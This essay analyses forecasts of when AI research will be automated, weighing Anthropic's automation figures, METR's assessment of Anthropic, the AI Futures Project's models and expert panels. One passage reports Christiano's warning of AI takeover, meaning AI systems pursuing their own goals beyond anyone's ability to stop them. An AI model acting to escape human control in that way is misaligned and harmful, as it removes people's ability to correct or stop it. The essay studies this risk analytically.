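Claude's 26% share of the work also cannot by itself explain the productivity gains that staff report. If Claude did that share with no human effort, and the rest went at its old speed, people would get through only about 1.35 times as much. For an overall labour uplift of 10, the work that people still lead would have to go more than seven times as fast as before. So either AI greatly speeds up work it does not lead, or the true uplift is much lower than 10.

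Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter was. Labs probably automate the easiest work first, and Claude's record when compared with good human decisions suggests that much of what remains will be harder.

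### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is essentially a doubling of progress that plausibly comes in substantial part from automation. The company's August Risk Report, which covers models up to July 15, acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted by Brinsa. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), partly because the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

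The private version, which METR read during its time at Anthropic, was less definite. Brinsa describes the differences. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, because a reader of the public version could easily have taken the true figure to be 1.3.

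METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can reach well before its models become dangerous. METR was more critical of the previous report, from February, finding that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

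By early November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position. It stated in the filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company also told TechCrunch its current models had not yet crossed it. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "may" commits Anthropic to little, but "imminently" is more informative.

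METR published its assessment a few days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted version. She based her conclusion on METR's finding that progress was about twice as fast as before and its view that automation is the main cause.

The second half of the argument is strong, because AI's share would still be substantial even if METR's guess of 80% is well off. The first half is much less certain, because METR's main AECI estimate is 1.9, just short of a doubling, and its team would not be surprised by 1.3. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest earlier pace was only 10% above that average, an acceleration of 2 becomes 1.8. Anthropic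 could also argue that a result for well-specified tasks does not establish a doubling for capabilities as a whole.

METR's "plausible" therefore fits the evidence better than Anthropic's "not yet" or Cotra's reading. Whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to how soon RSI might begin, but it affects what Anthropic's policy requires of the company. Anthropic may not be able to wait for a clear measurement, because the policy also applies when the company expects a doubling but has not yet observed one. Anthropic already forecasts the results of its future models, and METR saw some of those forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details.

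## Forecasts built on models and trend lines

Anthropic keeps most of its forecasts of future models private. The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates several years later in December 2025 and has been moving them earlier ever since. In its November 2026 update, every forecaster now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. The forecasts use several methods, but most of their data comes from Anthropic.

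| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) | Lifland's median for AC | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | somewhat after 2027 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | New model, in which AI helps less before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating when AC arrives |
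| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The first row uses an older milestone, the superhuman coder, which is slightly harder to reach than AC.

### From a scenario to a model

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

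A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at each step tends to predict events too early. Suppose a project has five steps, each of which usually takes four months but has a one in four chance of taking a year. The scenario would have the project finish in 20 months, but the chance of no delays is only 24%, and the most likely total is 28 months. The authors' median forecasts were later than 2027.

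The timelines model they published with the scenario gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder. Its replacement in December 2025 gave 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed this shift more to changes in the modelling, mainly a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research early on, than to anything that had happened in AI that year. Kokotajlo wrote that the new model conflicted with his intuition, but he mostly went with the model.

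### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates a leading lab many times, with different guesses for the model's parameters. Each simulation needs a value for the AC requirement, the effective compute at which AI could take over all of the lab's coding. Until August 2026, the forecasters based this value on METR's time horizons. They guessed the length of task that an AI would have to complete with 80% reliability, then extrapolated the trend in time horizons to that length.

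If the current 80% horizon is two hours and AC requires three working years, or about 6,000 hours, the horizon has to double 11.6 times, which takes 64 months at 5.5 months per doubling. If AC requires only one working year and each doubling takes four months, the wait falls to 40 months. Kokotajlo made both changes in April 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, he shortened the doubling time because METR's revised tasks and the newest models showed faster growth, and he lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland also shortened his doubling time, to 4.5 months.

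The date also depends on whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones, which past data can't settle. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the forecasters expect doublings to get faster eventually. The 40 months in the example become 26 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or 64 if each takes 10% more.

The model then simulates how quickly the lab meets the requirement for AC. As AI takes over more of the coding, the lab can set up more experiments, though it still needs chips to run them. The forecasters' median for ρ, the parameter for how well labour and compute substitute for each other, is −0.15. If the two inputs count equally, ten times the labour with the same compute gives 2.9 times the research output, and unlimited labour gives about 100 times. The extra research improves the lab's algorithms, with diminishing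 returns as ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the next AI model, which can automate more of the coding.

Growth in chips and staff eventually slows in the simulations, which counteracts this loop. Since August, the simulated lab also has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, so very fast take-offs have become less common.

The model treats research taste as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. In August, Lifland estimated that the best researchers have about four times the taste of the median researcher. An AI that improved from median to top taste would therefore help about as much as running four times as many experiments, with no extra chips. If taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, progress can keep accelerating through taste alone. This happened in 38% of simulations using Lifland's parameters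 in the original version of the model.

There is little direct evidence about research taste. In August the forecasters cited unpublished results from P-Zero Research, a new organization, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Those results led Lifland to assume slightly faster improvement.

### A simpler model and its criticism

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters and depending too heavily on time horizons. Changing only the parameter for whether doublings get faster could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters had already answered similar objections, saying that they used time horizons only to set the requirement for AC and had wanted to include other methods but ran out of time before launch. They added two other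 methods in August, so the criticism seems to have been right on this point.

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters. If AI does a fraction f of the research tasks and never holds up the rest, people can concentrate on what remains, and the uplift is

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles research output, automating 95% multiplies it by 20, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In the model, the share of tasks automated rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa also left out research taste and any speed-up in the doublings, to keep the forecast conservative. The median forecast for 99% automation is 2032, and most simulations give 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. He concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it.

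The gap between 2032 and the AI Futures Project's dates exists partly because the milestones differ. An uplift of 100 is much more than the 20 that Kokotajlo considers enough for AC. The rest of the gap comes mainly from assumptions about how quickly automation spreads. Kwa assumed that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year at the start of 2026, so with his range for the steepness of the S-curve, uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months. He also assumed an uplift of only 1.3 to 2 in January 2026. METR's November assessment implies a labour uplift of at least 4, which would mean a doubling time of roughly 3 to 6 months. The acceleration at Anthropic would therefore have been faster than both METR's simple model and the complicated one predicted.

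### Extrapolating uplift

In August, Lifland and colleagues made coding uplift their preferred basis for forecasting AC. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kwa's equation gives some justification for this. When f follows his S-curve and effective compute grows at a steady rate, the gain grows exponentially. The wait for AC is

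months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for AC. The full model's median requirement is 32, which he thought a little too high because labs can also use AI for coding in ways that are less efficient than human work.

If Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold uplift, the gain has to rise from 3 to 19. That takes log₂(19/3), or 2.7, doublings, which is about 13 months. Counting from the post's publication in mid-August 2026, AC arrives in September 2027. A second calculation, using Kokotajlo's own estimates, assumes the true uplift was 2. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and AC arrives in May 2028.

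Overstating the gain threefold therefore makes the forecast only eight months too early. An error in the doubling time can matter just as much:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from Anthropic's surveys, after the correction for Mythos Preview, and the seven-month figure comes from METR's survey of technical workers. The 1.2 figure comes from METR's second trial and is probably too pessimistic for a frontier lab.

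The constant doubling time is the weakest assumption in this method. In the full model, growth in uplift speeds up towards the end because AI eventually does all the coding, leaving no human tasks to cause delays. But the last tasks could also be much harder than the rest, in which case uplift would stall at a high level for a while. The forecasters have a parameter for this too, but they have no data from a lab that has been through this stage.

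The August update also introduced a method based on revenue. A leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the forecasters guessed what a company would earn when it reached AC and inferred its capability from that. Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him more confident. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he chose the parameters for all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

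Their uncertainty remained very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC was January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November forecast

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was their main reason for bringing SAR forward to 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. These are the methods behind the update:

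| Method | Date for SAR | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The faster recent pace in METR's assessment |
| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | Staff reports |
| Share of research tasks automated | late 2027 | Anthropic's automation data |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | METR's acceleration for July, staff reports for December |
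| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | An assumed software intelligence explosion |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027, or later with a second filter | METR's assessment |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent pace and estimates when it will match that of the best human researchers. The earlier and later dates differ in whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters.

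Each ECI point now seems to add more uplift than it used to, and the method based on ECI points extends that increase in a straight line. For example, if a point added 4% a year ago and adds 10% now, it would add 16% a year from now. The method gives a date of July if there was no meaningful automation 12 months ago, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within a year. If staff reports are accurate, automation started earlier and grew more gradually, and the method gives December.

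For the filtered model, the forecasters kept the August assumptions but used only the simulations that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. In most of these, AI's research taste had already reached that of a median human researcher by September, so AI was close to SAR. The resulting median, February 2027, is the most aggressive date in the update. It moves later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the gain above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months, and most simulations that passed only the first filter grew faster than that.

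Filtering treats METR's estimate as correct, so the estimate heavily influences the result. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. Suppose a fast world has a 4% chance and a slow one 96%, and METR would reach its finding 80% of the time in the fast world and 10% of the time in the slow one. The finding then raises the chance of the fast world to only 25%. To raise it above half, the finding would have to be more than 24 times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. Otherwise, the August model must have been wrong to consider the fast world so improbable. The forecasters clearly believe it was, since they have begun looking for the error, but then it is odd to rely on the few simulations from the same model that survive the filter for a date.

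These six methods provide far fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. The filtered model and the research taste method both depend on METR's assessment, and the forecasters used the first to check which parameters were plausible for the second. The July version of the ECI method relies on the same acceleration. Cotra also extrapolated from METR's assessment to reach a more dramatic result, superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

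Excluding METR's estimate leaves dates of late 2027 from the automation data, and December 2027 and mid-2028 from staff reports. These are only slightly later, so the case for 2027 does not depend on METR alone, though it relies heavily on Anthropic's own figures.

### Davidson's toy model and the feedback loop

In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens, so the model can't be evidence that one will. The forecasters infer that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive some time in 2027, because it has to come before superintelligence.

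Davidson's reasoning about whether an explosion will happen is more useful. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: a more capable model provides more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and greater effort produces a more capable model. He thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had believed. They also strengthen the third link a little, because some recent progress came from new methods that made advances easier, not from additional effort.

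The middle link changed least. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though compute could still become a limit later. If labour and compute count equally, a threefold software speed-up is impossible only when ρ is below about −0.63, so the doubling does not rule out the value of −0.4 from studies of manufacturing.

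For this reason, Davidson greatly changes his expected date for automating AI research but only moderately changes his odds that an explosion follows. The AI Futures Project's figure for TED-AI depends on both when AI research is automated and whether an explosion follows. A lab could reach SAR in late 2027 and still need another year or more to build AI that beats experts at everything.

### How the forecasts have done so far

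*AI 2027* included enough numerical predictions to be tested. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's pace on each measure. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation by October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly a third of the forecast.

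Across the combined measures, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. Progress on time horizons was graded 1.04, or on schedule, against the curve the forecasters' model should have produced, but only 0.66 against the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

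The scenario's take-off begins about 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, take-off would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and lead to superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026 the preliminary grade for the pace of progress had risen to 75%, and in August the authors gave a range of 70–90%.

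A critic objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the measure closest to recursive self-improvement, how much AI speeds up the lab's own software research, progress was only 17% of what the scenario had forecast. The authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which is a fair point about AI's usefulness but weak evidence about its effect on research. They had already listed the research speedup as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

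In November that measure went from the worst result to one of the best. Lifland and colleagues now put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Some of that change is real, because AI improved a lot during 2026. But AI research did not go from far behind schedule to ahead of it between August and November, so probably either the February grade was too low or the November estimate is too high.

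Other extrapolations from the same period were also too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that his own trend-based projections for the end of 2026 had been too low. In March 2025 he had argued that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, which many readers dismissed as hype.

### Two reversals in a year

Both of the AI Futures Project's large revisions depended on estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. In December 2025, a lower estimate moved the forecast dates three to five years later, and METR's higher estimate then moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo ended up close to his original forecast, and the intuition he set aside in December looks better than the model he trusted.

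Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. In August, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. His chance of SAR by the end of 2027 must have been lower than his chance of AC by then, probably 15% or less. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a 15% chance should later rise above 50% no more than 30% of the time, so one such jump is unremarkable. The model's result is harder to excuse, because by the same rule a chance below 4% should rise above 50% less than 8% of the time.

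The authors did not find a convincing explanation either. They listed possible errors in the model's parameters and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Until they know what went wrong, they can't be confident that the filtered forecast is free of the same error.

METR's estimate is uncertain enough to allow a third reversal. Its team would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it has sped up progress only about 1.2 times, which matches the forecasters' figure for May and would remove most of the reason for the November revision. An acceleration of 3 times would make even February 2027 more plausible.

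Mowshowitz thinks that the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. The record partly supports this criticism, since the forecasters brought their dates forward in April, August and November, and a forecaster who responds fully to each piece of news should not keep moving in the same direction. His figure for SAR seems better, because so much of the November update depends on a single uncertain estimate.

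The sharpest disagreement is over whether the trends describe real work. Naam compared the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario with those inside OpenAI and Google at an 80% success rate, and found that the scenario's were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for any forecast that takes time horizons literally, including the AI Futures Project's forecasts up to April. It is less of a problem for the November forecast, which relies on how much AI speeds up a lab rather than how long it can work alone. An AI that handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they have enough of those tasks.

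But SAR has to work without human researchers, and a lab cannot remove them while AI fails at most of its longer tasks. Naam considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two labs, but Anthropic has not published internal data that would show whether it is.

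## Forecasts from experts, lab insiders and panels

Most people who forecast AI progress, whether researchers, company insiders or professional forecasters, weigh the evidence and name a year or a probability without using an explicit model. Their forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, but many are about different events, and some were out of date within months.

### What researchers expected in 2025

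For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seven participants came from a search of papers on the subject, eight from conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier lab, and nine were academics. The sample probably overstates concern, because people who don't take the idea seriously are less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

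Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The interviewers asked no standard question about dates, but participants clearly disagreed about timing. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be the harder part. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical.

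Participants also suggested milestones that would change their minds, and several of these have since arrived:

| Milestone suggested in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI completes 40-hour tasks | Reached: GPT-6 Astra manages about a working week |
| Labs keep their most advanced systems to themselves | Reached at Anthropic, which has no plans to release its Model 2 |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of correct code | Probably reached for software that is easy to check |
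| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Disputed: estimates for Anthropic run from about 4 to 12 |
| AI trains a 7-billion-parameter model with very little help | Partly reached: agents do the later training of models with up to 4 billion |
| AI invents a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works at 30 billion parameters | No clear public example |

One lab researcher predicted that AI would reach the first milestone, a time horizon of 40 hours, in spring 2027. He assumed that time horizons would double every four months and that 40 hours was five doublings away. AI reached it about half a year earlier than he predicted. But the milestones that AI has clearly reached concern coding and long tasks, where both the labs and the academics expected progress. The last milestone depends on new ideas that work at scale, so the record so far does not settle the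 argument between them.

### Anthropic's forecast and Greenblatt's 6%

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In an essay on the same idea, Dario Amodei wrote that such systems would work alone for days or weeks, and that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

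Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (autumn 2025). He took powerful AI to mean, at least, AI that can do all or virtually all AI research without people. If AI obviously can't do this by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as wrong. He assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at 6%.

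Greenblatt also estimated that, if Anthropic's forecast was right, research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and about 5 times as fast by September. Anthropic has roughly kept to this schedule on speed. Its staff reported a twofold gain in February and a fourfold one in April, and METR's autumn assessment implies a labour uplift of about 4 to 5.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only about a twofold speed-up in research engineering by early 2027.

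The schedule's milestones for autonomy look far out of reach. Under the schedule, AI should usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months by September, and do virtually all research engineering by December. Yet Anthropic says that Claude leads only 26% of the company's AI research, and Naam's comparison implies that AI inside OpenAI was 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The forecast for early 2027 will therefore almost certainly be wrong, although the speed-up that was supposed to produce the predicted outcome has arrived.

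In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt roughly halved his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years. In April 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

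The main reason was a set of very large software projects in which an AI can write its own tests and keep working until they pass. With an hour or two of initial guidance, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code quality was low. He estimated that time horizons on such tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, whereas he had expected them to be about four times as long.

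His April forecast also used a slightly easier milestone, AI R&D parity. A lab reaches parity when it would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of the post, lists his probabilities for parity as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. His median was early 2031, and Cotra's for a comparable milestone was early 2030.

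### Clark's 60%

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives a chance of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. He expects a smaller demonstration sooner, with a model well behind the frontier.

Clark argues that AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. AI can already do much of this. He did not expect full automation in 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creative insight, which AI had not yet shown in a major way.

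Todd says AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Clark's own reasoning, 30% is probably now too low, but he warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. If full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

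Clark's essay also undercuts his company's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, which he still supported in September 2025. Powerful AI could automate AI research, among many other things, so his 30% chance of automated research in 2027 implies a much smaller chance of powerful AI by early that year.

### Christiano's warning

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and nobody can stop them. This is the most alarming public forecast from anyone so close to a leading lab. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback while at OpenAI, later served as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's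 board. He once argued that take-off would be slow.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on November 16, Christiano spoke as a private citizen and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them much. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk at nearly 50% over three years if the labs take no proactive steps.

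The takeover figures are poor evidence about dates because they also depend on how well people control the AI. The one-in-three figure is more useful, because AI that is much better than people at almost everything could also do AI research. Christiano must therefore see at least a one-in-three chance that AI could replace a lab's researchers by November 2027, assuming no slowdown.

### Panels and surveys

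In the summer of 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on general questions.

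The groups nearly agreed when told to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' figure hardly changed, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%. So the groups differed mainly over whether AI would become that capable. With so few participants, the medians are only suggestive.

The event they considered unlikely may already have started. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did in the period starting in March 2024, and Epoch AI had already found a 90% speed-up at around that date. Together, these estimates imply a pace nearly four times that before March 2024. If the capability indexes track effective compute reasonably well, Anthropic would only have to sustain this pace until late 2028 for the event to occur.

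The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, polled in April and May 2026, gave much later dates for a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters gave this an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. The experts' median was 2050.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. Its median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and its median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. From three hours in April, AI would reach eight by early autumn 2026 if horizons double every four months, and by February 2027 if they double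 every seven. This is a good reason to suspect that the forecast of 2047 for something much harder is also too late, though it does not refute it.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In the August survey by Sacher and colleagues, 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mostly about how fast it will improve.

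### How much of the disagreement is real

| Event | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Anthropic | March 2025 | Expected |
| Powerful AI by early 2027 | Greenblatt of Redwood Research | autumn 2025 | 6% |
| Threefold acceleration for two years, before 2029 | METR's specialists and superforecasters | summer 2025 | 20% and 8% |
| AI R&D parity | Greenblatt of Redwood Research | April 2026 | 19% by end of 2027, 30% by end of 2028 |
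| AI able to train its successor without people | Clark | May 2026 | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |
| AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Anthropic staff and US adults | August 2026 | 91% and 39% of respondents expect it |
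| Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely |
| Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Christiano, to Patel | November 2026 | About one in three |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel | November 2026 | About 2028 |

Clark and Greenblatt wrote about nearly the same event within about a month of each other, but Clark's probability of it happening by the end of 2028 is twice Greenblatt's. Greenblatt gives only about 26% for full automation, which is closer to what Clark describes.

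The gap between Greenblatt's 19% and the AI Futures Project's November forecast is due much more to when the two forecasts were made. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out between them. In August, Lifland had also thought such an early date unlikely.

The gap between Christiano's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's is harder to explain. They forecast different events, and "every occupation" is a severe test, but a superintelligence much better than people at almost everything would pass that test, or come close, soon after it appeared. Six months of news also cannot explain a gap of two decades, unless the panel has since changed its mind completely.

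Subtracting medians can also exaggerate how far apart two milestones are. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a gap of about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. His medians are further apart because they also account for many futures in which each step takes a very long time, and those delays add up.

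### Insiders, outsiders and the people they listen to

Lab staff see models months before anyone else, and they remember which objections turned out to be wrong. They also work for companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. Some academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought this led the labs to exaggerate. Lab researchers noted a subtler effect: the strongest believers leave universities to join the labs.

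Lab insiders have the best recent forecasting record, but their timelines need lengthening. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders said would take six months usually took between six and 18. Amodei, for example, expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025, but in May 2026 Anthropic's own figure was still only "more than 80%". If powerful AI likewise takes one to three times as long as the official forecast, it will arrive between early 2027 and late 2030.

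Commercial interest explains Christiano's warning less well. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Stopping would be expensive for the company whose foundation he helps oversee. But he has spent much of his career working on the danger he describes, and people who choose that career tend to find the danger plausible to begin with.

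A bigger problem is that many of these forecasters read and advise one another. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Greenblatt's critique of Anthropic before he published it. Kokotajlo later used a private estimate from Greenblatt when judging how much AI speeds up coding. Clark cites Cotra, who works at METR, which began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The day after Christiano's interview came out, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it had added to his reasons for expecting drastic change within months.

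It is sensible for forecasters to listen to well-informed people, but doing so makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose four forecasters privately expect 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2034, and each moves halfway towards the group's average. Their dates now span three years instead of six, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The shift in November 2026 also had a common cause. Mowshowitz treats the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's predictions as reactions to the same METR assessment, so they should not count as separate confirmations of it.

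Base rates from outside the field can help correct for AI researchers' long history of promising too much, but the result depends on which history one picks. 2027 looks far too early given the predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s, while the forecasts of the past two years suggest distrusting cautious dates. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, for example, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one 21 months after the survey. The recent history is probably the better guide to the next benchmark. The older one still deserves some weight in estimating when a lab could do without its researchers, because nobody has yet seen AI replace a whole profession of this kind.

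### The case for later dates

Even if everything METR found at Anthropic is correct, full recursive self-improvement could still come well after 2027. Most of the speed-up so far comes from people working faster with AI's help, and replacing those people would require AI to become good at the part of research where it has improved most slowly.

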